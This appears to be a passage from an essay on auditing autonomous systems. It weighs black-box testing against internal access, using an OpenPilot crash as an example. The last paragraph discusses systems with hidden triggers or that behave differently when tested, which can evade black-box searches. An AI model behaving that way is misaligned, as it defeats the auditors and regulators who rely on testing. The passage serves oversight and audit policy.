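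Norden and colleagues argue for black-box testing of the whole system because testing components separately misses failures in how they interact, and adding test equipment inside a system can change how it fails. Their search needs only one number from each run, so a manufacturer can cooperate with a regulator without revealing its design. Peled and colleagues add that even when a system's internal structure is available, using it to design tests may bias the tests.

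One of the OpenPilot crashes supports both sides. Low sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning system did not allow enough for that uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the other car. Neither part had failed badly, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem. But Norden and his co-authors could explain the crash only because OpenPilot's code is public and they could read its internal output.

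Black-box access is therefore enough to show that a system is unsafe, because a violation can be confirmed without examining the system's internals. Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger for claims that a system is safe. If a system misbehaves only when a hidden trigger is present, or behaves differently when it is being tested, a search can finish without finding a violation. An auditor who can inspect the software has a chance of finding such behaviour, but nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to rule it out. It makes sense for a regulator to accept violations found by any competent black-box search, but to require internal access before relying on a search that finds none.
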